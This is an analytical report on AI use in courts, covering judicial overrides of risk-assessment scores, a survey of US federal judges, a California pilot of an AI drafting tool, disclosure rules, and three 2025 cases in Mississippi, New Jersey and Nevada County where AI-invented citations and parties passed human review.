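A minority of the 62 bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues (2025) outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Both groups could have the same override rate. An older study, *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that overrides by officers who supervise offenders in the community did not improve prediction.

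To know which kind of override it had, a court would need a record of the official's view before they saw the score, the score, the final decision and what happened afterwards. Noti and Chen (2022) show why the official's initial view is valuable in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, which reanalyses an experiment where laypeople predicted whether defendants would break their release terms, saw an algorithm's prediction and could then revise their own. People's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In about a third of those, they made their prediction worse after seeing the algorithm's. A log of only the final answers would have recorded these changes as agreement.

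Noti and Chen then trained software to show the advice only when it was likely to help. In an experiment with 1,096 participants, people accepted 74% of the selected advice, compared with 31% when they saw advice every time. They also raised fewer false alarms (23% instead of 38%) but missed more of the people who broke their release terms (51% instead of 42%). A court would have to decide whether it wanted fewer false alarms at the expense of more missed violations.

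A court should also withhold the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, because even first impressions may differ when officials know a score is coming.

### Who benefits when judges depart from the score

In Virginia, judges' departures varied with defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants tended to get longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against another racial group may explain some of this. Case differences missing from the data could also contribute.

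Unequal patterns in judges' decisions can be justified. Risk tools commonly score young defendants as higher risk, while a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy. Both can be right, because the tool predicts whether a person will offend and the judge decides how much punishment that person deserves. Leniency for people with jobs is harder to defend if it mostly reflects sympathy for defendants who resemble the judge.

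An overall override rate can hide these patterns. For example, a judge might depart from the advice 20 times in each of two groups of 100 defendants with the same scores. If 15 departures are lenient and five are harsh in the first group, and five are lenient and 15 are harsh in the second, the override rates are equal even though the judge has treated the groups very differently. Courts should therefore record the direction of each departure and compare people who had the same score and the same advice.

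Fewer overrides wouldn't necessarily make decisions fairer, because any bias in the tool would pass into them. Martínez Garay's team found that RisCanvi seemed to give unusually high risk ratings to inmates with mental health problems, addictions or very poor living conditions, though not to foreigners. Dribia found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the short screening version more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. A validator who rarely overrides the rating would leave most of the people it misses without the protection they need.

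### From a score to a draft

Evidence about risk scores applies best to tools that also produce one visible answer, such as the offence labels in the Turin proposal. A clerk either keeps the label or changes it, and researchers can count the changes. The evidence applies much less well to software that drafts rulings.

A commissioner who releases someone against the tool's advice has rejected the whole recommendation, so the decision can be counted as one override. Changes to a draft ruling can't be counted this way, because a judge who reverses the result may still keep the draft's account of the facts, its choice of precedents and most of its wording. The judge may also overlook a witness the draft left out.

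Judges can also usually weigh a score against a view they form from other material. Dane County's commissioners heard from both lawyers, and even Utah's judges had the officer's statement. But a judge who reads a draft before the file, or instead of it, can take their view from the draft. The frequent overrides in American bail hearings are therefore weak evidence that judges would resist a persuasive draft, although judges can at least check its account of the evidence against the file.

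Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 Spanish provincial court decisions from 2024 that cited a ten-factor risk table as a compelling reason to grant or refuse temporary release. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court tried to limit this kind of reliance. Because the Spanish rulings name the table, a lawyer can see its role and challenge it, whereas a sentence that a judge copies from an AI draft isn't labelled that way.

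With some changes, Dane County's method would work for drafts. A court could have the software write a draft for every case but show it to the judge in only a random half of them. Readers who didn't know which cases were in which half would then compare the final rulings with the files. If a witness missing from the draft was also missing from the ruling more often when the judge had seen the draft, the draft would be the likely cause. Studying whole files would take far more work than counting rearrests.

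## Surveys and procurement: what judges and courts report doing

Without such trials, outsiders learn about AI in judges' chambers mostly from what judges tell researchers and from the contracts that courts sign. These sources are reasonable evidence of which tools courts use and for what, but poor evidence of whether anyone checks the output.

### A random sample of federal judges

The best survey so far covers US federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges then in active service. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) responded. Linna knows of no earlier survey of federal judges' AI use that relied on a random sample (Northwestern Engineering, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*).

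Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most popular were the AI research feature in Westlaw (38.4%), a legal database that judges already knew, and ChatGPT (28.6%). Of the 110 judges who answered a question about specific tasks, 30% reported using AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only two used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, five to inform decisions and two to make them. The logs of JudgeGPT contain far more delegation, but they come from Pakistani judges using a purpose-built assistant, so the two groups are not closely comparable.

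Legal databases hold real cases, so the preference for them is understandable, and one judge gave this reason for wanting to use the AI in Westlaw or its main competitor, Lexis. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, are less confident in these tools. They cite an evaluation, which one of them co-wrote, in which leading AI legal research products gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The products have changed since, but in August 2026 Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's tool to compare several states' open-meeting laws, and for Pennsylvania it analysed a law on municipal pension funding. That law exists, so a clerk who checked only for invented statutes would have missed the error.

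### Who answered, and how candidly

Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points. That figure covers only random sampling error and holds only if the 390 judges who didn't respond resemble the 112 who did. If the nonrespondents were half as likely to have used AI, the share of users in the whole sample would fall from 62% to 38%. If 80% of them had used it, the share would be 76%. The lower figure is plausible because judges who are enthusiastic about AI have a reason to answer a survey about it, and the higher one because judges who would rather not reveal their use have a reason to ignore it.

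Some of the judges who responded gave inconsistent answers. Fifteen reported using at least one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, but two questions later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The researchers deliberately didn't define AI, so some judges may not have counted an occasional Westlaw query. Another respondent reported using no AI tools but had a spouse who used AI and passed on the research findings.

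Judges were also under some pressure to give a respectable answer. The questionnaire required an email address, so they had to trust the researchers' promise of confidentiality. Several respondents mentioned recent news about judges whose rulings contained AI errors, and one wrote that publishing an opinion with invented citations would be a reason to consider resigning. A judge who had drafted an opinion with AI might well have left that box empty. I would therefore treat the figures on drafting and deciding as minimums, and the figure for legal research as more reliable.

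### What clerks use and what judges allow

Judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves. About 40% reported that staff used it for legal research, and 45% believed that their staff didn't use AI at all. These answers are second-hand, and a few respondents said they didn't know what their clerks used. A clerk's memo looks much the same whether the first list of cases came from a keyword search or a chatbot, and a judge who receives it has no particular reason to ask. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate staff use than to overestimate it.

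One clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The clerk mentioned this to the judge, who didn't know which tool the clerk had used.

In the same survey, a third of judges permitted or actively encouraged AI use in chambers, 38% discouraged or prohibited it, 24.1% had no official policy, and the rest had no staff. The judges' comments show that these categories are less informative than they appear.

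| Policy the judge selected | Share of 108 judges | What one judge with that policy wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | AI may not generate the content of orders or opinions |
| Permitted | 25.9% | Clerks may start their research with AI in Westlaw or Lexis |
| Discouraged, not formally prohibited | 17.6% | Research only, with independent verification |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Clerks may use AI for legal research in Westlaw, but for nothing else |
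| No official policy | 24.1% | Westlaw or Lexis products for research, but not for drafting |

Judges in all five rows could run their chambers in nearly the same way. The 20.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how many chambers don't use AI, and the 24.1% doesn't mean that a quarter of clerks can use AI however they like.

Even a real ban is hard to enforce. Ho and Martin point out that a clerk can use a personal device and that an ordinary Google search now returns an AI summary. Penalties for using AI may make things worse by encouraging clerks to hide it. One judge wrote that anyone caught using AI would probably lose their job. That mainly gives clerks a reason to keep quiet, and the judge then reviews a memo without knowing that it needs a different kind of review. Another judge allows AI but would dismiss a clerk for citing an invented case, which gives clerks a strong reason to check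 their citations.

About 45% of judges reported that court administrators had offered them no training, and another 16% weren't sure. Only 29% had attended any, and the share was 17% among district judges, who run federal trials.

### No question about checking

The researchers didn't ask whether or how judges verify AI output, how often they find mistakes, or whether they tell the parties. The survey therefore can't show how well the approval step works in federal chambers, and its 60% figure isn't evidence for or against human oversight.

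Some judges raised verification without being asked. Several require their clerks to check every AI result independently. One worried about glossing over a nuance that doing the work personally would have revealed, and thought AI multiplied that risk. Another, who has between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, doubted being able to spot invented citations in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. Judges know what a careful judge is supposed to write, so these comments are better evidence of what they worry about than of what they do when they are busy.

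A follow-up survey could ask judges about one ruling, such as the last one where AI helped with research, and whether they opened each source it cited. It could also question clerks separately and anonymously. Large differences between their answers and their judges' would be a finding about supervision.

Open Legal Blog Archive's *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (2025) mentions a nationwide survey of US courts in which 17% of respondents said their courts used generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images. This doesn't contradict the 60% figure, because judges can use the AI tools that come with their Westlaw subscription even if their court has no official tool. The CCPE study describes what prosecution services had adopted and leaves out anything individual prosecutors do on their own.

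### An AI clerk in Los Angeles and Riverside

Procurement records can show some of what surveys miss, because a contract specifies what a court may do with a tool. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) draws on documents, emails and interviews to describe the agreements that two large California courts signed with Learned Hand, a company that makes a drafting and analysis tool of the same name.

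The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Judges or staff upload the case materials and choose a type of motion (a request for a ruling). According to an announcement by Learned Hand, they receive an organised record, legal research, analysis, a draft and a citation check. Every output links to its source in the case file, and the software makes several "verification passes", though the company doesn't explain what these check. *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (KFI AM 640, 2026) reports that the tool can also draw on samples of a judge's own writing. A draft in the judge's style may need less editing, but it also lacks one of the signs that the judge didn't write it.

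| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main uses | Research, summaries of motions, draft tentative rulings | Research memos for judges |
| Human review | Judge must review and edit the draft | Attorney prepares the memo, judge decides |
| Possible expansion | Criminal, family and probate cases | No set criteria |

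A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge can issue before a hearing so the parties know what to argue about. Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* quotes Los Angeles Times reporting that drafts of these rulings must be reviewed and edited. In Riverside, the judge is further removed from the AI's work because an attorney reviews it, and the judge sees a memo that may not show which parts came from the software.

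It isn't clear whether Los Angeles has used the tool on pending cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing involves only motions that judges have already decided. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and Learned Hand described judges using the tool to prepare "cases before them" in its announcement. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said the six judges mainly use it for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. Those tentative rulings may only be exercises on motions already decided. Both courts refused to say whether the parties know that the tool is being tested on their cases.

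### From civil motions to criminal cases

The Los Angeles contract permits use on criminal motions to suppress, in which a defendant asks the judge to exclude evidence, and on motions for post-conviction relief, in which someone already convicted asks the court to reopen the outcome. It would also allow use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Slayton and Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, deny any plan to do this, and the court says no such use has begun. But two judges remember the leaders of the court's criminal branch raising the possibility at a presentation in March 2026.

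The Riverside emails show more about how a court might choose the next task. Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and then expanding quickly. He asked a court executive to list the motions "that generate the most pain". For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. Choosing tasks this way is a sensible way to find where staff need help, but it leads towards the cases where human review is hardest, because a judge can't quickly reread a record of several thousand pages to see what the draft left out.

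Source links don't show what an AI left out. Ho and Martin describe a test of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on a federal rule that had drawn 88,800 public comments. The model produced a well-organised memo with precise citations in 18 minutes. They discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each search.

### The case for the pilot and the case against

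The courts' main argument is workload. Los Angeles receives about 1.2 million new cases a year, or roughly 2,000 for each of its nearly 600 judicial officers. Klapper doubts that hiring could keep up. The court's spokesman compares the tool to the research attorneys and law clerks who have long summarised filings and drafted for judges. Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology committee, thinks courts have a duty to find out whether AI has a place in their work, and a pilot with six judges is a cautious way to do that.

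Klapper also argues that software is easier to test for bias than a human judge. I think this is his best argument, but the company hasn't yet published its results for bias or accuracy. The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. It hasn't explained in detail what would justify using the tool in criminal or family cases. If the tests do use decided motions, the court could easily publish how often the draft missed an argument that the judge had addressed, which would be much more useful.

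One of the two judges who spoke anonymously to CalMatters fears that courts will "get stuck" to the AI's first analysis. Agudo and colleagues' experiments give this fear some support, since people judged less accurately after seeing a wrong rating first. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender, considers Racial Justice Act petitions too nuanced for AI because they can turn on the racial undertones of particular words. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, is on the other side of those cases but also worries about using AI for criminal motions, where a mistake could imprison someone wrongly or free someone who should be convicted. He would limit AI to routine, repetitive work.

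Ho and Martin propose that courts run their own secure test environment, where judges could compare models and study their failures before using them on live cases. Courts would then depend less on a supplier's account of its own product. England may move faster on criminal work. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to try AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases.

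### How editing a draft removes the duty to disclose it

California has had statewide rules on generative AI since September 2025 (Judicial Council of California, *Amendment to the California Rules of Court*, 2025). A court that doesn't ban the technology must adopt a policy on it. *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026) found that most of the state's 58 superior courts, which hear trials, have chosen to allow it. The policy must require disclosure when a work given to the public "consists entirely" of AI output. It applies to court staff, and to judges only when they are not deciding cases. A separate standard recommends that judges who are deciding cases "consider whether to disclose" AI use.

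The Los Angeles and Riverside policies both require disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot have to edit the AI draft, which keeps a human involved but also means that AI no longer wrote the whole document, so the judges don't have to disclose its use. Riverside's memos aren't made public, so the question of telling the public about AI doesn't arise.

An earlier draft of the Judicial Council of California's rule would have required disclosure when AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a public work. Twelve of the 19 people and organisations that commented raised the disclosure rules, and many asked what "substantial" meant. The task force behind the rule deliberately dropped this wording. It thought a definition would be premature, according to its report included with the council's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). It also feared that a broad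 duty would cover harmless uses such as a research tool or a grammar checker, make the public distrust sound work and discourage staff from using helpful tools.

Those are fair objections to a label on every document that has passed through a grammar checker, but they apply much less well to software that drafts the ruling. The same task force concluded that California's code of judicial ethics probably forbids judges to have AI decide issues or write their opinions for them, and it left the details to the state's judicial ethics committees. Eight months later, the Los Angeles court began testing a tool that drafts tentative rulings. The court could argue that a judge who edits a draft has written the opinion, and no published ethics opinion seems to settle the point. In September, CJEO's *Formal Opinions*, the website of one of those committees, listed two formal opinions for 2026, which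 concern a colleague's spouse and former mentees.

Lawyers in California may soon have to disclose more about their use of AI than judges. In August 2026, legislators sent the governor SB 574, which would require attorneys to disclose when they use generative AI to produce court documents, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026). In July, Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026) described the bill as also imposing safeguards on judges, but the courts' summary mentions duties only for attorneys.

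### Contesting a ruling without knowing how it was made

A party can challenge many mistakes without knowing where they came from, first at the hearing on a tentative ruling and later on appeal. But a party who suspects that the judge let the software decide can't argue this on appeal without evidence, and the finished ruling won't contain any. Suing the judge is unlikely to help, because judges are immune from suits over their judicial acts. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* reports that in August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed, on this ground, a claim that a state judge had delegated her ruling to AI. Immunity doesn't prevent an appeal or a disciplinary complaint, but both require facts that only the court has.

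Conflicts of interest are another example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind Learned Hand, and any of them could be a party to a case in Los Angeles. Someone suing Google would surely want to know that a Google model helped draft the ruling. Ho and Martin also warn that an AI company could learn from a judge's prompts how to argue its own case.

Secrecy about AI use also hides repeated errors. Suppose the tool regularly overlooks one kind of argument in long motions. Each losing lawyer sees a single ruling that missed a point, which happens with human judges too. If judges disclosed the tool in their rulings, a public defender's office could compare fifty of them and find the fault. The League of Women Voters' *Artificial Justice?* suggests asking candidates for judge in Los Angeles for their views on AI, but without disclosure nobody can compare the answers with what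 sitting judges do.

Prisoners without a lawyer have the least chance to object. They file Racial Justice Act petitions directly with the court, which appoints counsel only if it finds that the case has merit. A judge who attended the March presentation said the branch's leaders described a tool that would draft tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. If a draft missed the strongest passage in a petition and the judge accepted the draft, a lawyer might never read the petition.

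A bare notice that "AI was used" wouldn't help such a person much, and it could invite appeals against sound rulings. California's rule already has a better statement for works written entirely by AI, which names the system and describes how the court used it. Courts could attach the same statement to any ruling where AI summarised the filings or drafted the reasons. They could also send each party the software's summary of that party's own arguments before the judge relies on it. This would reveal nothing about the judge's thinking, and the person who wrote the arguments is most likely to notice what is missing.

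## Case reports: when AI errors passed human approval

In three American cases from the summer of 2025, lawyers noticed that documents from a judge's chambers or a prosecutor's office contained quotations, court decisions or people that didn't exist. The officials responsible later acknowledged that AI had played a part, or appeared to have. Such inventions are called hallucinations.

### An order with eleven extra plaintiffs

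In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June, in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch. On 20 July, federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law for a short period while the case continued.

According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the order listed eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the lawsuit, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants nobody had sued. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, such as "critical race theory". It also claimed without evidence that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes, and cited written declarations from four people who,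 the appeal court later said, "may not even exist".

Finding these mistakes took no legal skill, since the complaint lists the plaintiffs and anyone can search a statute for a phrase in seconds. The state's lawyers seem to have been the first to compare the order with the case file, and on 22 July they asked the judge to clarify the order.

The next day, the court removed the order from the docket (the public list of documents in the case) and replaced it with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original and mark it as superseded. The court refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

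The corrected order still cited Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, a decision no court ever made. The newspaper Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month, but the order still contained it when the case reached the appeals court.

### What the judge's explanation covers

Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate in October to ask about the errors. In a reply sent through the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. This one reached the docket before any of that review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight".

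That explains the first order reasonably well, but not the second, which the court issued after the state had pointed out the errors, when everyone in chambers had a reason to read closely. Wingate's letter doesn't mention the Cousins citation or describe how anyone checked the replacement. Either the replacement also skipped the normal review, or a reviewer read it and didn't look the case up. The latter is more worrying, because an invented case is about the easiest AI error to find.

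The letter also leaves out who posted the draft and whether the judge had read it. Arrington writes that Wingate signed the order. If he signed without checking it, the approval step took place and failed. If a staff member posted the wrong file, the judge may never have approved that text. More reading time might help prevent careless approval, but it won't stop a clerk from uploading the wrong document. The filing software could prevent that by blocking publication of an order until the judge has confirmed that exact version.

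Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently before he sees it, and has a Westlaw printout of every cited case attached to the final draft. The printouts would have exposed Cousins, which doesn't exist, but not the four missing witnesses or the invented wording of the law. Attaching the cited declarations and sections of the statute would expose those errors too, with little extra work.

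### Why the appeal court sent the case to another judge

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law for longer, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Nobody can tell that from a finished order, but they might be able to from a record of the drafting, if it showed whether Wingate had reached his conclusion before the citations appeared.

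On 22 October 2026 the court vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the case transferred to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The court didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. It relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose, so no one outside his chambers has established what the clerk typed into Perplexity or what it returned.

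The ruling doesn't establish that AI errors alone are enough to cancel an injunction, because the majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It accused his court of manipulating the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". Smith suggested that "perhaps, being charitable" the AI was to blame for this, but a judge who lets software misapply the law is still responsible for the order. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which cancelled the injunction and moved the case, so only two of the three judges endorsed the criticism.

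The plaintiffs suffered the most immediate harm, although they had no control over how Wingate's chambers wrote the order. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and the plaintiffs have to ask a new judge for protection. The legal errors alone might have caused some of this.

The appeal judges could read the original order because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Smith wrote that they were "lucky" to have it. Wingate had assured the administrative office that the court clerk's office would also keep a copy, but the public could no longer find the order on the docket. Wingate worried that people without lawyers might cite the flawed version. His concern was reasonable, but marking the order as superseded, as the state had asked, would have dealt with it.

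### A similar draft in New Jersey

Three weeks before Wingate's order, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. On 22 July 2025 the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to him about errors in the ruling. Grassley (2025) listed three kinds in his own letter to Neals: quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations from court decisions that didn't contain them, and wrong outcomes for cited cases.

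Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Lichtman hadn't asked him to reconsider the result, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, and Lichtman's letter didn't mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In late August, Neals issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the case.

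In October, after Grassley asked for an explanation, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had announced the ban only orally. He has now put it in writing. A written ban is clearer but, like the bans in the federal survey, it gives anyone who breaks it a reason to keep quiet. Requiring staff to mark any research done with AI would help the reviewer more.

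Neals and Wingate both wrote that drafts undergo "several levels of review", and both called the published version a draft that "should have never been docketed". Given the shared wording, they may have had the same advice on how to reply. If both accounts are accurate, unreviewed drafts reached the public docket in two courts within three weeks, which suggests that the step between finishing a draft and publishing it deserves as much attention as the review.

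It's hard to say whether the New Jersey errors did lasting harm. Neals wrote that the quick withdrawal avoided irreparable harm, and the unchanged result gives this some support. But the same judge reconsidered a question he had already answered in public, and the CCJE's warning about anchoring applies to a judge's own earlier draft as well as a clerk's. Having a second judge read the file afresh would have been a better test of whether the false quotations mattered, though it would have taken much more work.

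### False citations in a bail case

The third case comes from Nevada County, California, where Kyle Kjoller was in jail on firearms charges. In August 2025 his lawyers filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to rule a detention unlawful. The prosecutor's response cited eight cases. Three of them didn't exist, and three others didn't support the prosecutor's claims about them, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. The response also relied on an irrelevant provision of the state constitution.

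The prosecutor first told the defence that she had been "going too fast in her research", and a later brief called the mistakes "scrivener's errors" (copying slips). The defence found similar errors in other cases from the same office and asked for sanctions, including $23,000 for the time its lawyers spent uncovering them. The state appeal court twice refused, ABA Journal reports, but it ordered a new bail hearing, so the false citations evidently didn't persuade it to leave Kjoller's detention as it was. The prosecution later won a conviction.

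In January 2026 the California Supreme Court required the appeal court to order the district attorney to explain why he shouldn't face sanctions, according to Mealey's *California Top Court Wants DA's Explanation For Possible AI Errors* (2026). The following month his office conceded that errors in four cases bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. According to Government Technology, the office attributed the serious errors, made over about four weeks in August and September 2025, to two deputy prosecutors who had not properly checked the AI's output.

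The office also audited its briefs from the previous 18 months. It found some minor citation problems but concluded that AI didn't appear to have caused them. This is weak reassurance because the office was checking its own work, and it isn't clear whether it has published the audit. Checking citations can also expose an invented case, but it can't show whether a prosecutor asked a chatbot to write an argument and never considered whether it was right.

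### The junior prosecutor's account

In August 2026 one of the prosecutors, Madison Maxwell, gave her side in a sworn declaration, which Johnson (2026) describes in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* for CalMatters. Maxwell, who was in her first job after law school, had handled three of the four cases, including the one with the habeas petition. She stated that her supervisor, Lydia Stuart, had urged prosecutors to use AI although the office had no policy or training on it. When the mistakes came to light, Stuart allegedly refused to let her report them immediately to the court and the defence.

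Maxwell used AI to edit her documents and didn't know that it could insert cases that don't exist. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for research expects new citations, but someone who asks it to tidy up a finished brief may not look for any and will probably reread it for style. Software could prevent this fairly easily by listing every citation or factual claim in the edited version that wasn't in the original.

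The declaration also shows how hard it is to trace errors without a log. Maxwell says that her diabetes was unmanageable at the time and caused brain fog, and that she still can't tell with certainty which errors came from her own drafting, the illness or the AI. If she had kept both the text she entered and the AI's output, comparing them would answer most of that question.

Maxwell was arguing that she should not face sanctions, so she had a reason to shift blame to her supervisor. The office didn't immediately respond to CalMatters. If her account of the delayed disclosure is true, it's the most serious allegation in the case, because a decision to keep quiet leaves a judge relying on law that the office knows to be false, when a prosecutor could correct a careless citation with a phone call.

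Days after the declaration became public, the appeal court moved towards an independent investigation. CalMatters reported that the court had appointed a judge to consider sanctions against the district attorney, Jesse Wilson. *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, a page by Civil Rights Corps, which represents Kjoller, reports only that the court had announced it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence. Neither account reports any findings, so it remains unclear who approved what and whether anyone will be sanctioned.

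### Who noticed, and what they could still see

| | Mississippi | New Jersey | Nevada County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law clerk, with Perplexity | A law school intern, with ChatGPT | Two deputy prosecutors |
| What failed | Draft skipped review, and an invented case survived the correction | Draft skipped review | Deputies didn't check the output properly |
| Who raised the errors | The state's lawyers | The company's lawyer | The defence |
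| What record survived | Original order, as an exhibit and in court archives | Draft opinion, in court archives | The filings and a sworn declaration |
| Cost to the officials | Judge lost the case, unspecified action over the clerk's conduct | Unspecified action over the intern's conduct | Undecided |
| Cost to a party | Plaintiffs lost their injunction | Company waited weeks for a valid ruling | Defence spent time it valued at $23,000 |

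In each case an opponent did the checking that the office should have done. All three opponents had lawyers with a reason to read closely, and some knew the facts better than the person who wrote the document. Lichtman, for example, could ask his client whether it had said what the judge quoted. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond, so there is usually nobody to point out errors. The California Public Defenders Association similarly argues that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light.

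The surviving records show the false text but not how it got there. In their explanations, none of the officials described saved prompts or AI replies, which New York's courts now treat as institutional records. Outsiders therefore know who used AI mainly because the people in charge eventually told them. In New Jersey, a footnote in the corrected opinion said that a preliminary draft had been issued "inadvertently" but did not mention ChatGPT. Law professors quoted in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* thought the two federal judges might never explain whether AI was responsible.

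Both judges explained what had happened because a senator asked, and the Senate Judiciary Committee published their letters in *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The letters were useful, but relying on senators to ask isn't a good permanent arrangement, because it covers only the cases that make the news, and politicians may be more curious about rulings they dislike. A court rule could require any judge who withdraws a ruling because of AI errors to state on the docket which tool was involved, who used it and which check failed.

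### Judges, prosecutors and private lawyers

Private lawyers face the most direct penalties. In 2025, a panel of California judges fined a Los Angeles-area lawyer $10,000 for filing a document with more than 20 made-up quotations. In a Massachusetts insurance case, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

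Enforcement is still patchy. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks these incidents, has counted more than 130 in California, while judges there have fined 19 lawyers and self-represented people since the $10,000 ruling. Most of these incidents seem to have ended without a fine. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a penalty one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the State Bar, which licenses and disciplines lawyers. The judge presumably wanted to punish the lawyer without automatically involving the State Bar.

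Courts can sanction prosecutors in the same way as private lawyers. In Kjoller's case, the appeal court seriously considered sanctions only after an order from the state's highest court. A prosecutor's false citation can do more damage than one in an insurance dispute, because it may help keep a person in jail. This is a good reason to investigate prosecutors at least as readily as private lawyers.

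Neither federal judge paid a fine, and professors thought discipline was unlikely for both. There are sound reasons to be slow to punish judges for their rulings. A disciplinary body that could penalise legal mistakes could also penalise unpopular decisions, and appeals already exist to correct mistakes. But citing a witness who doesn't exist is different from reading the law in a controversial way, so a disciplinary rule could cover only sources that nobody in chambers opened and exclude the judge's reasoning.

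The current pattern is hard to justify by the harm done. The judge and the opponent can check a private lawyer's invented citation before it has any effect, but a judge's order containing one takes effect immediately, and the losing side has to persuade the judge to admit the mistake or pay for an appeal. Having a case reassigned to another judge is embarrassing, and the Fifth Circuit's criticism will probably affect Wingate's reputation for the rest of his career. Still, reassignment mainly protects the parties, and a fined lawyer is publicly embarrassed too.

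Both judges wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the conduct of the clerk or intern but didn't describe it, so outsiders can't assess how these junior staff were treated. The cases only partly fit Elish's moral crumple zone, because the intern broke a rule and anyone drafting an order can check who the plaintiffs are. But it is the judge's job to ensure that an intern can't cause an unread opinion to appear under the judge's name.

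Responsibility in Nevada County could be divided in a similar way. Maxwell could have opened the cases she cited within minutes, so inexperience only partly excuses her mistake. If the office encouraged AI use without providing training, it would be responsible for that. Stuart would be separately responsible for any decision to delay disclosure. A single fine against whoever signed the brief would not address the last two failures.

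Courts could also give more weight to how someone responds to an error, as distinct from the error itself. Neals withdrew his opinion within a day and admitted in his next opinion that he had issued a draft by mistake, though he did not mention the AI. Wingate's court corrected its order just as quickly, but backdated the replacement and refused to restore the original. A lighter penalty for prompt, full disclosure would give a junior lawyer like Maxwell a reason to insist on reporting a mistake.

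### What the known cases leave out

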